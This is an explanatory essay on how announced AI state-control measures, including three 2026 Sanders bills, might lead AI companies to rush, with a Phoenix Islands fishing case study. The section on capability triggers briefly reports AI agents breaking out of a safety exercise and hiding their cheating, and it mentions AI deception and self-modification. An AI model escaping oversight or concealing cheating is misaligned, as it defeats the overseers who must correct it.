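# Do announced state-control triggers make AI companies race? How firms act before such laws take effect

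## What a state-control trigger is and why a firm might hurry

A state-control trigger is a legal condition that, once a company meets it, allows or requires the state to take ownership of the company, direct its work or halt it. The condition can be a level of revenue, an amount of computing power, a capability an AI system has gained, or an event such as a serious accident. For example, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a recent U.S. Senate bill from Bernie Sanders, would give the federal government half the stock of AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts.

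Executives can read such a condition long before it applies to their company. They could use that time to slow down and prepare, or to grow faster, train more powerful systems and make the company difficult to take over. In the second case, the law would have sped up the AI development it was meant to control.

Ordinary regulation leaves a company under the same ownership and control. A developer that must publish its safety tests or report accidents still decides what to build, and its shareholders still own what it earns. Once a state-control trigger is reached, some of those decisions or some of that ownership pass to the government. Some rules are harder to classify. A ban on training any system above a certain size resembles regulation, but it amounts to a halt for a company that has already reached that size, so it counts as a trigger.

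A takeover without notice also differs because nobody wrote down the condition beforehand. In June 2026 the US government had Anthropic restrict access to Fable 5, the public version of its most capable model. The Cairo Review essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes officials, intelligence agencies and cloud companies improvising that decision. Anthropic had no published threshold to act before. Fear of such an intervention may change what a company does, but the company has no date to plan around.

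### The forms control can take

The mildest form of state control is a shareholding. The Council on Foreign Relations tracker *Washington's Growing Portfolio* lists thirty deals since January 2025, worth $26.7 billion, in which the US government announced direct ownership, including a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* calls this a marked shift, because Washington had for decades preferred grants and tax incentives and mostly avoided owning shares.

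Shares alone may bring the state money but very little say in what the company does, while board seats bring a vote. The state can also hold a veto without owning much of the company. Its "golden share" in US Steel lets it block factory closures, a move of headquarters and some capital spending. According to the Washington Examiner's *List* of such interventions, the administration used that power to stop the closure of a plant in Illinois.

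The state goes further when it directs a company's work, telling it what to make or whom to serve. In February 2026 the Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial production for national defence, to make Anthropic change its terms of service. jhallard points out in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that it is still unclear how the act could have applied. The state can also halt a training run, a release or a whole line of research. The most extreme form of control is full ownership, by purchase or seizure.

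These forms are hard to rank by how much they cost the owners. A long halt takes none of their shares but may leave the company with nothing to sell, while a 5 percent state stake still leaves them with 95 percent of a working business.

One view, called "soft nationalization", holds that the American government would take control gradually, through many separate measures: reporting duties, government staff inside the company, licences for large training runs, security clearances, limits on customers and minority stakes. On this view, the government wants particular things, such as early knowledge of dangerous abilities, access for the military and denial of the technology to China. It can get each of them with a narrower tool than ownership, so total takeover would be a last resort. Popular accounts of nationalization tend instead to picture the state merging the leading companies all at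 once into a single project, like the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb.

The Cairo Review essay puts the steps in an order. Officials first seek visibility, through reporting and testing. Next comes conditional permission, with a government say over some training runs and releases, and after that operational integration, meaning classified work and state priority over hardware. Only if all this fails, or a crisis intervenes, does outright nationalization become a serious option. The essay names four developments that could push Washington further along:

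- a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold, for instance in cyberattack or biology
- a major training run that regulators learn about too late
- military dependence on the models
- a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough

None of these is a trigger in the legal sense, because no statute attaches a consequence to them. A U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closer, but it would commit the government only to planning. Officials would prepare options, "including potential nationalization", in case superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) seems likely to arise.

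The gradual view seems right about ordinary times. Its weak point is that most of the obstacles to a takeover are legal and commercial, and a frightened enough government might override them. The essay itself makes an exception for a sudden jump in capability. If the view is right, the incentive to hurry changes, because a company faces a series of small restrictions, some with notice and some without, rather than a single deadline.

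### What an AI developer could hurry

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI systems at or near the limit of what anyone can build. The usual American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. To train a system, a developer runs calculations on thousands of specialized chips, often for months, until the system's internal numbers (its "weights") produce useful behaviour. Lawmakers often measure a system's size by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and a common legal threshold is 10^25 operations.

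Most obviously, such a company could speed up its work on capability. It could start the next training run sooner, cut the months of testing before release, or put more of its chips into research. Once people rely on a model, banning it takes something away from them, which is politically harder than banning one that is only planned.

A company that expects trouble can also hurry to grow. It can spend money to gain users, revenue and data centres, cutting prices or signing for more buildings than it would otherwise want. It can also increase lock-in, which makes it hard for others to do without the company or rearrange their dealings with it. The Cairo Review essay describes the leading labs as embedded in cloud contracts, chip purchases, energy deals and consumer platforms. It predicts that a direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional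 law that nobody could settle quickly. Each additional contract adds to the questions a takeover would have to settle.

But triggers tend to measure capability and scale, so a company that grows fast to protect itself may reach the threshold sooner.

### Four dates, and a fifth that may matter more

Four dates matter to anyone trying to act before a law binds them: its proposal, passage, effect and enforcement. Tax economists call the time from proposal to passage the "inside lag" and the time from passage to effect the "outside lag" (Leeper, Walker and Yang 2011, *Foresight and Information Flows*). Enforcement can begin years after the law takes effect if the agency in charge has no staff or a court intervenes. The announcement window runs from when people expect a rule to when it binds them, so it may open before anyone has drafted a bill.

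Under the Sanders bill, companies would get nearly all their warning while it was still uncertain whether the bill would become law. It was introduced on 18 June 2026, according to the U.S. Senate record, and could take years to pass or never pass. If it were enacted, the tax would apply to existing companies after only 90 days, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act bill summary*.

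The fifth date is the cut-off date, which determines whether something counts as existing before the rule. It can differ from all four of the other dates. If lawmakers set it at the day the bill is proposed, a company that starts building after reading the bill is too late, even if the law takes effect years later.

Early news of a policy can make people do less before it takes effect. In a simple growth model by Leeper and colleagues, a tax on output falls on old and new capital alike. When people learn two quarters ahead that the rate will rise, they invest less, and capital drops sharply one quarter after the news, before the rate has changed. With the parameter values used in the model, the immediate response to news of a tax two quarters away is only about 27 percent of the response to news of a tax one quarter away. That figure would be too low for a data centre, because capital in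 the model wears out after one period and real investors in long-lived assets look further ahead. Still, the model counts against the idea that any announcement makes firms rush to invest. The studies of actual tax cuts that Leeper and colleagues survey find anything from almost no effect of an anticipated cut to a strong short-run contraction.

### What a company can do in the meantime

A company that sees a trigger coming has roughly six responses, and it can combine them.

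- It can accelerate, doing more of the restricted thing or doing it sooner (anticipatory acceleration).
- It can entrench itself, gaining users, contracts or assets that a later law will find costly to undo.
- It can comply early, cutting back or adapting before anyone makes it.
- It can stay under the threshold. It may do so in substance, by training a smaller model, or on paper, by splitting one business into two.
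- It can move value out of reach, for example by shifting patents, staff or computing to another country, or by paying cash to shareholders while they still own everything.
- It can wait, which costs nothing now and makes sense if the law may well die in committee.

Complying early can also be a way to seek better terms. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relays a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, floated the idea of each leading AI company handing over 5 percent of its equity, far less than the 50 percent that Sanders' bill demands. Industry advocates of the idea are discussing stakes of 1 to 5 percent, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026), an article on the president's interest in such stakes. The same article reports that Altman had been pressing the idea on the administration over the previous year, so the offer was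 not simply a response to Sanders.

### When rushing pays

Whether a company rushes or carries on as normal depends on a simple calculation. Let V be the value of the position it is building, such as a data centre network or a large customer base. Let c be the extra cost of building it in a hurry, and p the chance that the law arrives. In that case, the company keeps a share g of V if it built before the cut-off date, and a share s if it built after.

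A company that rushes can expect (1 − p)V + pgV − c. A company that doesn't can expect (1 − p)V + psV. The part of the story in which no law arrives is the same in both and cancels out, so rushing pays when

p(g − s)V > c.

Suppose a company has a position worth $10 billion, rushing would cost an extra $0.6 billion, and there is a one-in-five chance of the law. The company keeps 90 percent of the value under the law if it builds in time and 50 percent if it doesn't. The expected gain from rushing is 0.2 × 0.4 × $10 billion, or $0.8 billion. That exceeds the cost by $0.2 billion, so the company should rush. These numbers are invented. The table holds the position's value, V, and the extra cost, c, fixed and varies the others.

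| p | g | s | Gain from rushing | Extra cost | Rush? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | $0.8bn | $0.6bn | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | $0.4bn | $0.6bn | No |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | $0.4bn | $0.6bn | No |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0 | $0.6bn | No |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0 | $0.6bn | No |

When g equals s, the company never rushes, even if the law is nearly certain and will take half of everything it has. It may well build less, like the investors in the tax model, but it has no reason to build sooner. The company hurries only if the law treats early and late builders differently, and a harsher law makes it hurry more only if it widens that difference.

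The break-even chance in the first row is only 15 percent. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to become law under Republican control of Congress (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026), but a bill with a one-in-five chance is also unlikely to pass, and that chance is above break-even. The estimate also depends on who wins elections and which form of control a company has in mind. In a September interview, President Trump ruled out nationalizing the labs but said "I might" about taking shares in them (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Some executives think nationalization is much more likely. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, has told his peers to expect it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

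### Why early builders might keep more

Part of the gap between g and s comes from the text of the law. Legislators often exempt what already exists or treat it more leniently, a practice known as grandfathering. The legal economist Shavell (2008) argues that adjusting to a new rule is costly, and that the change brings only the benefit it adds beyond compliance with the old rule. Society is therefore sometimes better off letting existing activity continue.

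Kaplow (1986), by contrast, argues in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* that a change in the law is in many respects like any other business risk, and that leaving companies to bear it seems more efficient than government relief. Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, develops the point most relevant to haste, which is that relief weakens people's incentive to anticipate a desirable change in the law. A company that expects an exemption has little reason to build something the coming law would allow.

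The two positions lead to different conclusions about a company that built after reading the bill. Kaplow's argument applies fully to such a company because it had warning. But closing a data centre built in a rush costs as much as closing one whose owners suspected nothing. Lawmakers who consider only the costs they face when they decide will be tempted to spare both, and a company that foresees this has a reason to hurry even if the bill contains no exemption.

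Kaplow's *Transition Policy* sets out a range of options for lawmakers, from compensation and grandfathering, through delayed or partial application, to immediate and even retroactive effect. Grandfathering pushes g towards 1. Applying the rule to everybody immediately closes the gap between g and s on paper. Lock-in can reopen it if officials find in practice that they can't enforce the rule against a company that hospitals and ministries depend on.

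### What the rule leaves out

The formula leaves out rival developers. V depends on what they do, and a company may rush because it expects them to rush.

It also treats p as fixed, although a large, fast-growing company can change the odds of the law. Growth may alarm legislators. In the example above, if rushing raised the chance of the law from 20 to 40 percent, the company would end up with an expected $9.0 billion either way and would gain nothing from haste. Growth may also make the law less likely, through lobbying, grateful customers and a government that has come to need the product. A company could then profit from haste even under a law that treats early and late builders alike, although the table shows no reward for rushing in that case. If g and s are both 0.5 and rushing cuts the chance of the law from 20 to 5 percent, the company gains an expected $0.75 billion at a cost of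 $0.6 billion.

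## Three American bills of 2026 that would take over or halt AI companies' work

Companies rush to build before a law takes effect when the law will leave early builders with more than late ones. Three AI bills that Senator Bernie Sanders put forward in 2026 differ widely in how much they would reward building early. One would take half the stock of the larger AI companies and give them almost no reason to build early. Another would freeze construction of AI data centres, the warehouses of chips on which models train and run, giving the owner of a nearly finished site a strong reason to finish before the freeze begins. The third would ban superintelligence and pause work on other large systems, and how much it would reward haste depends on what happens to existing models.

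None of the three bills is law. All were introduced in the 119th Congress, and any that haven't passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Sanders or another member could reintroduce them, perhaps with different thresholds and dates. A company that plans around the 2026 versions is therefore guessing at both the terms of a later bill and its chances of passing.

### Who would owe the stock tax

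The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would work through the tax code. The U.S. Senate text would tax any corporation or partnership that does AI business in a tax year beginning after 31 December 2025 and takes in more than $200 million from that business in the calendar year in which the tax year begins. A chipmaker could owe the tax without training a model, because AI business includes AI data centres, the chips and other hardware inside them, and advanced robotics, as well as "AI services", meaning the development, distribution or sale of any model whose training took at least 10^25 operations.

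The bill counts receipts from all of 2026, including the more than five months before Sanders introduced it in June. On a plain reading, one qualifying year is enough, so a company that earned $300 million from AI in 2026 would still owe the tax if it fell below the threshold before Congress voted.

A developer couldn't avoid the bill by splitting into smaller companies, because the bill adds together the receipts of companies under common control. Business customers would have to report large AI purchases to the tax authorities, which would make hidden revenue easier to spot. A developer also couldn't rely on keeping training just under 10^25 operations. The Treasury would adjust that figure every year to allow for more efficient training methods, so 9 × 10^24 operations might be enough to meet the threshold the next year.

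A company can avoid the bill by actually keeping its AI revenue below the threshold. Suppose a company is worth $2 billion and has AI revenue of $190 million. If it crosses the threshold, its owners keep only half of it, so they would gain only if the company were then worth more than $4 billion. To stay below, it could turn customers away or give them its product free. Neither would have to slow its research, because the main test is revenue. A laboratory that trained enormous models and sold very little would owe nothing, even though the bill's sponsor wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

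### How the tax dilutes the owners

A company would pay in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury 50 percent of the company. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue 100 million new ones, because issuing only 50 million would give the Treasury just a third of the resulting 150 million. Someone who held 10 million shares before would keep them, but their stake would fall from 10 percent of the company to 5 percent.

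Later the company gives its staff 10 million new shares. Without a further rule, the Treasury's stake would fall to 100 million of 210 million shares, or 47.6 percent. The bill therefore also taxes later share issues, so the company must give the Treasury another 10 million shares.

| Stage | Old shareholders | Staff | Treasury | All shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 100m (100%) | 0 | 0 | 100m |
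| After the tax | 100m (50%) | 0 | 100m (50%) | 200m |
| After the staff shares | 100m (45.5%) | 10m (4.5%) | 110m (50%) | 220m |

Issuing the staff shares early would have changed nothing, because the company would have begun with 110 million shares, the Treasury would have received 110 million, and the total would again have been 220 million. Promising shares early doesn't help either, since the tax applies when an employee receives them, whatever the date of the award.

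The Treasury would take half of every class of share, including the shares with extra votes that founders often hold and any that a company created before the law took effect.

The penalty for paying too little raises the target from 50 to 60 percent. In the example, that means 150 million new shares beside the original 100 million. The provision is loosely drafted, and a literal reading could add the penalty to the ordinary tax instead of raising the total to 60 percent, which would leave the old owners with even less. A company that fails to file a return owes an extra $1 million, a trivial sum at this scale.

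### Why growing faster brings no exemption

A company worth $100 billion that could add $20 billion of value by building new data centres would give up half of the total whether it built before or after the law. Its owners would be left with $60 billion either way, before the cost of building. The bill has no exemption for existing data centres, models or contracts, and no lower rate for the largest companies. In the decision rule, g equals s, so a company gains nothing by rushing.

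If the law seems likely enough, it could even discourage building. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and would be worth $12 billion, and the owners could pay themselves the $10 billion instead. If they invest, they would have $12 billion without the law and $6 billion with it. They do better to take the cash if they think the chance of the law is above one in three. At the one-in-five chance used earlier, they would still invest.

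A company can shield its cash only by paying it out before the tax applies. After that, the Treasury owns half of any money still in the company's bank account, just as it owns half of a data centre. The bill therefore gives the company more reason to pay money out than to build or wait.

### Taking the money out first

The bill has no provision for recovering dividends that a company paid before the tax. If the $100 billion company in the earlier example has $20 billion in spare cash and keeps it, the Treasury and the owners each end up with $50 billion in shares. If it pays the $20 billion to its shareholders before the tax, the Treasury gets half of an $80 billion company. The owners then have $20 billion in cash and $40 billion in shares, $10 billion more than if the company had kept the cash.

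The drafters did consider share buybacks, in which a company uses its cash to buy its own shares from investors. These shares still count when the Treasury works out what it is due. Suppose the company spends its $20 billion on 20 million shares at $1,000 each, leaving 80 million in private hands. The Treasury still receives 100 million new shares, which give it 55.6 percent of an $80 billion company. The private owners, including those who sold, end up with about $55.6 billion, which is less than they would have had with a dividend but more than the $50 billion they would have had if the company had kept its cash.

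That calculation is uncertain for two reasons. The buyback clause has no starting date, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers shares the company bought before the law passed. The clause is also hard to reconcile with the main rule, which sets the Treasury's holding at exactly 50 percent.

A company without spare cash could borrow money and pay it out to shareholders, since the tax falls on shares, not debt. Lenders would limit this, and a developer that depends on investors for money can't pay much of it out. Profitable chipmakers and cloud companies could do this more easily. Any company that does it has less money for the chips and training runs it would need to race.

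### Leaving the country, or splitting in two

Opponents of the bill have focused mainly on the risk that companies would leave. Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) reports predictions that the tax would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive work offshore. It also quotes a policy analyst who called the idea "nutty".

For existing companies the bill makes this harder than the critics suggest. An AI company that moves its legal home abroad by selling itself to a new foreign parent still counts as American if its former shareholders own more than half of that parent. The threshold for other kinds of company is 80 percent. The AI company also counts as American if its managers mostly work in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income is there. Companies with substantial business in their new home country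 are exempt. Changing the legal address alone wouldn't be enough, and moving laboratories and data centres takes years.

The rules on moving, however, take effect 90 days after enactment, along with the tax, and contain no cut-off date for the move itself. A company that finished moving before they took effect could at least argue that it had escaped them, so the bill may reward leaving early even though it doesn't reward building early. The critics' case is also stronger for companies that don't yet exist, because a founder can start in London or Singapore and never have an American company to move. The tax falls on "any corporation or partnership", without the word "domestic", but it is unclear how far the Treasury could enforce that against a company founded abroad.

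Within 90 days of enactment, the Federal Trade Commission would also require companies that combine AI with other businesses to separate their AI work from the rest. The AI company could not run or finance another kind of business, share directors with one, or be owned by one. Google, for instance, could no longer pay for Google DeepMind out of its advertising income.

Delay wouldn't postpone the tax beyond that deadline. But before the split, the parent could decide which patents, staff and cash went to each side, and the tax would apply only to the AI side. The parent would also have its last chance to fund its AI unit with advertising money. That is a reason to spend early, but the Treasury would then take half of whatever the parent had put in. A parent that thought the law was likely to pass would probably do better to keep its money on the advertising side.

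### Fighting the bill, and what half the votes would do

A company can also try to stop the law from passing. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, puts the fund's value at an estimated $7 trillion at current valuations. If the owners stand to lose roughly that much, lowering the bill's chance of passing by one percentage point is worth about $70 billion to them combined. Growth, like lobbying, can lower that chance, so the stock tax could still encourage companies to rush, but only as a way to resist the bill.

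I don't expect companies to have a strong incentive to expand in order to defeat the bill, because every AI company would share the benefit while each pays the full cost of its own expansion. The owners of a $100 billion company gain $0.5 billion for each percentage point by which the bill's chance of passing falls.

Sanders argues for public ownership on the grounds that AI rests on the knowledge and creative work of millions of people, who should share in the wealth and "have the ability to slow it down". A seven-member commission would vote the Treasury's shares and place representatives on company boards. Those representatives could put public safety ahead of profit without breaking their duties to the company. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a decision that needs a majority but would need other shareholders to pass one.

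It would also own half of every large American developer, but the bill forbids the commission to use its votes in a way that coordinates how rival companies compete. The commission could probably object to a dangerous project at one company on safety grounds. An agreed slowdown across OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is what would relieve each company's fear of falling behind, would be much harder to reconcile with that clause.

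### A freeze on building data centres

Unlike the stock tax, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, would treat a data centre differently depending on whether it was finished before enactment. From the day of enactment, construction or upgrading of AI data centres "may not commence or proceed". Builders would have to stop work on half-built sites, but owners of finished sites could go on running them, since the bill bars only building and upgrading.

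The freeze has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws on a long list of subjects, including federal approval of AI products before release, protection of workers against displacement, and a right for communities to reject a data centre. One of those laws would also have to end the freeze explicitly. A company with an unfinished site could wait years.

Under the decision rule, a company that finishes a $10 billion data centre in time keeps its full value, so g is 1. If the company doesn't finish, s might be 0.3, because the site may stand idle while its equipment ages. With a one-in-ten chance of the law, finishing early is worth 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) × $10 billion, or $0.7 billion. That would justify spending $0.6 billion on overtime and express deliveries, at half the probability used in the earlier example. These figures are invented, and the reward may be larger, because once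 nobody can add new capacity, a finished data centre is scarce and its owner can charge more.

The same clause discourages companies from starting new sites. If construction takes three years, a company may have spent billions on an unfinished building by the time the freeze arrives. Waiting would be safer, as would building in small stages that are each useful when complete. A freeze that looked likely should therefore lead companies to finish current sites sooner and postpone new ones, so more computing power would come into service in the short run but less in the longer run.

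Companies that finish building before the freeze might also see their lead shrink, because the bill bars upgrades to existing sites. It doesn't define an upgrade, but its definition of a data centre includes the server racks, so replacing old chips with better ones could well count as one. A company that expected this would want to install the newest chips it could get, with spare power and cooling, before the freeze began.

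The bill could still cover a small site. Its definition includes sites above 20 megawatts with very dense or liquid-cooled equipment, but also any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. Connected sites under common control count as one, so a company couldn't avoid the 20-megawatt threshold by dividing a campus into 19-megawatt buildings.

Another clause would restrict building abroad by requiring the Commerce Department to stop exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. It would also take effect on the day of enactment, which gives companies a reason to ship chips beforehand.

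Enforcement looks weak. The bill sets no fines, though the Energy Department could demand documents, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. A company a few weeks from completion might carry on, although a court could presumably order it to stop.

The sponsors base much of their case on warnings from the industry. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. An American building freeze can't meet either man's condition by itself. The export ban gives other governments a reason to follow, but it doesn't guarantee that they would.

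Sanders introduced the bill on 25 March 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day. In April, LegisLetter's *S. 4214* (2026) listed no cosponsors. The bill's wording would reward builders for rushing to finish before the freeze, but its chance of passing matters more. If that chance is one in a hundred instead of one in ten, the gain from finishing early drops from $0.7 billion to $70 million and no longer covers the cost. Few builders can have thought the freeze likely enough to start rushing. A state or county freeze with a real chance of passing would be a stronger test of whether builders rush.

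### A ban on superintelligence, with a pause below it

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted at the announcement that the full text was not yet out. For twenty days, companies knew what the sponsors wanted to stop but not exactly what the bill would prohibit.

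The definition of superintelligence shifted in those weeks. Sanders and Casar's early summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a later version, in which a system has to beat humans in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover an AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Moving from "match" to "beat" gives developers more room below the threshold, and some might argue that they could still train one more generation of models without crossing it.

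In addition to its permanent ban, the bill would place a temporary pause on advanced AI, which its section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. According to Stan, the pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

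The permanent ban gives a company little reason to hurry. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so a developer would lose its system whether it was built before or after the law took effect. That holds as long as the government can enforce the order. A developer might hope that a sufficiently powerful system would make the government unwilling or unable to destroy it, and the bill can prevent that only by taking effect before such a system is built.

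The effect of the pause, by contrast, depends on how it treats finished models. The sponsors' September summary applies it to "advanced AI development". If companies could keep selling models they had already trained, a developer that finished a model just before the pause would have a product to sell throughout it, while a rival halfway through training would have nothing new. A longer pause would increase that advantage, and this one could easily last years, because Congress would have to fund a new cabinet department and officials would have to hire its staff and write its rules before anyone could resume.

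If a large developer had 100,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they would complete 4 × 10^19 a second and reach the threshold of 10^25 in about three days. In the twenty days between the announcement and the unveiling, they could have performed nearly seven times that many. Designing and testing a model takes far longer than twenty days, so no developer could have started from scratch in that time. But a developer with a model already in training could finish training sooner, or stop early and release what it had.

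If the pause also covered sales, this advantage would disappear, but legislators would then come under pressure to exempt models already in use. The charter rule would only limit the advantage of finishing early to the pause itself, because a company would need a charter to sell advanced AI afterward.

People who break the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face forced dissolution, the "corporate death penalty". These penalties would strongly deter anyone tempted to continue in secret, but not anyone who finished before the law took effect, because the US Constitution forbids criminal punishment for an act that was legal at the time. Harsher penalties would therefore give companies more reason to finish before the start date.

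### Triggers that depend on what a model can do

Computing power is fairly easy to count, but the bill would also ban systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. A strict regulator might find some of these in models already in use. The sponsors cite the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety exercise and tried to hide their cheating.

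A rule of this kind can reward developers for not testing their models for deception, because testing may produce the evidence that gets a model banned, and a developer that doesn't test has nothing to report. The sponsors propose to address this by having the new department monitor advanced systems at every stage of their life and by requiring plans before development begins.

That goes further than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from superintelligence, faults that bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* for not requiring disclosure before a company trains a model or uses it internally. The government might not learn of a dangerous ability until the public did. A Congress Docket summary also puts the bill's compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the Sanders bills, so a developer could train a much larger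 system before the law applied to it.

### The argument over the pause

The sponsors would reply that the companies are already racing. If a company is going as fast as it can, news of a pause can't make it go much faster. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outgrew their safeguards, and accuses all three of continuing anyway.

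I think this is right about the supply of chips and researchers, which no company can double in a month. It is less convincing about safety testing. A developer that normally spends two months checking a model before release could cut that to two weeks, and a deadline would give it a reason to do so.

Some employees of AI companies want the ban. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names two supporters, a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who expects the present course to end in catastrophe. Their support is somewhat relevant to whether companies would rush, because a company needs its engineers to release a model quickly, and some of them might refuse.

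Most objections to the bill concern what would happen once the pause began. Casar acknowledged that people in the tech industry and elsewhere oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. That same week, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States would stay ahead of China. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

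The bill would direct American diplomats to seek a worldwide ban, but the domestic pause would take effect without one. An American developer would therefore have two reasons to finish a model early: the domestic deadline and the prospect of having to stop while Chinese developers continued. In September Fortune judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, so neither reason can have mattered much at the time.

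## Fishing before the closure of the Phoenix Islands

The three AI bills looked too unlikely to pass for us to learn much from how companies reacted. Fishing is a better test because satellites can track boats daily and some governments have announced closures and then carried them out. The best-known case is the Phoenix Islands in the Pacific, where tuna boats more than doubled their fishing relative to nearby waters in the sixteen months before a ban. Researchers disagree about whether the coming ban caused the increase.

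### From a partial reserve to a full ban

The Phoenix Islands belong to Kiribati and lie about halfway between Fiji and Hawaii. Only one of the eight islands is inhabited, by fewer than 40 people, according to the Kiribati Ministry of Environment, Lands and Agricultural Development's *The Phoenix Islands Protected Area Management Plan 2015* (2021). The government declared a reserve there in 2006 and extended it in 2008 to about 407,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of California, which made it the largest marine protected area in the world at the time.

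For years the reserve protected very little of its water from fishing. Howard (2014) reports in *Pacific Nation Bans Fishing in One of World's Largest Marine Parks* that President Anote Tong had said the reserve would be off limits to fishing, but the government banned commercial boats from only about 3 percent of it, close to the islands. Industrial tuna boats fished the rest, and their fishing there increased steadily. In 2010, when the reserve became a World Heritage site, Kiribati promised to enlarge the closed zone, according to *Phoenix Islands Protected Area* (2025), an assessment by the conservation body IUCN.

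The earliest public mention of a full closure that researchers have found dates from 1 September 2013. Tong announced the closure at a conference in Washington on 16 June 2014, and the ban began on 1 January 2015. Boat owners therefore had six and a half months of official notice, but they may have had sixteen months of warning.

### Comparing two stretches of ocean

In *The blue paradox*, McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2019) examined what the boats did in that period. They used data from Global Fishing Watch, which collects the position signals that large ships broadcast and uses an algorithm to estimate when each ship is fishing. They calculated the hours of fishing per 1,000 square kilometres for each day from 2012 to 2016.

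Those hours might have risen that year even if boats weren't rushing, so the researchers compared the reserve with the waters around the Gilbert and Line Islands, Kiribati's other two island chains. Boats there faced similar national policies and mostly caught the same kinds of tuna. The two areas are also 500 to 1,000 kilometres from the reserve, which makes spillovers between them and the reserve less likely.

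The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose fishing rises from 10 hours to 25 in the reserve and from 10 to 12 in the comparison area. The method treats the 2 extra hours as something that would have happened anyway and attributes the other 13 to the coming ban. (These numbers are invented.) In its basic form, the study's equation for fishing on date t is

fishing = g(t) + γP + f(t)P + error,

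where P is 1 for the reserve and 0 for the comparison area. The term g(t) is the trend that both areas share, and γ is any constant gap between them. The term f(t) is the extra fishing in the reserve on that date, which the researchers allowed to vary over time so that they could see when the gap opened.

This assumes that fishing in the two areas would have kept following similar trends if nobody had expected a ban. No one can check that directly, but the trends were nearly identical from January 2012 to August 2013. The comparison area also includes the southern Line Islands, where Tong announced a closure within 12 nautical miles of the islands. If boats rushed there too, the study would slightly understate the rush in the reserve.

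The starting date is less certain. The researchers chose it based on Google searches for the reserve's name together with the word "closure", and they had no direct evidence of what boat captains expected. Companies that buy fishing rights from Kiribati might have heard about the plan earlier, and the 2010 promise gave them some reason to expect it. Others may have paid no attention until Tong's speech.

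### How much more the boats fished

Fishing in the reserve rose by 130 percent relative to the comparison area, where it barely changed. The gap was statistically significant from late 2013 until the ban at the 90 percent confidence level, a looser standard than the usual 95 percent. The gap remained when McDermott and colleagues accounted for sea temperature and the time of year, and when they used a different algorithm to identify fishing. Once the ban began, fishing in the reserve fell almost to zero.

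The central estimate is that the extra hours of fishing before the ban equalled the hours that the ban prevented in its first year and a half. It measures fishing time, not the number of fish caught. The researchers couldn't observe tuna stocks in the reserve, so they inferred that the extra fishing had left fewer fish than there would otherwise have been.

The researchers suspect that the true effect was larger, because the weaker protection of 2008 could have set off a rush to fish before their data begin. That is possible, but the 2008 rules closed so little water that they can't have given boat owners much reason to hurry, unless the owners believed the president's stronger promise.

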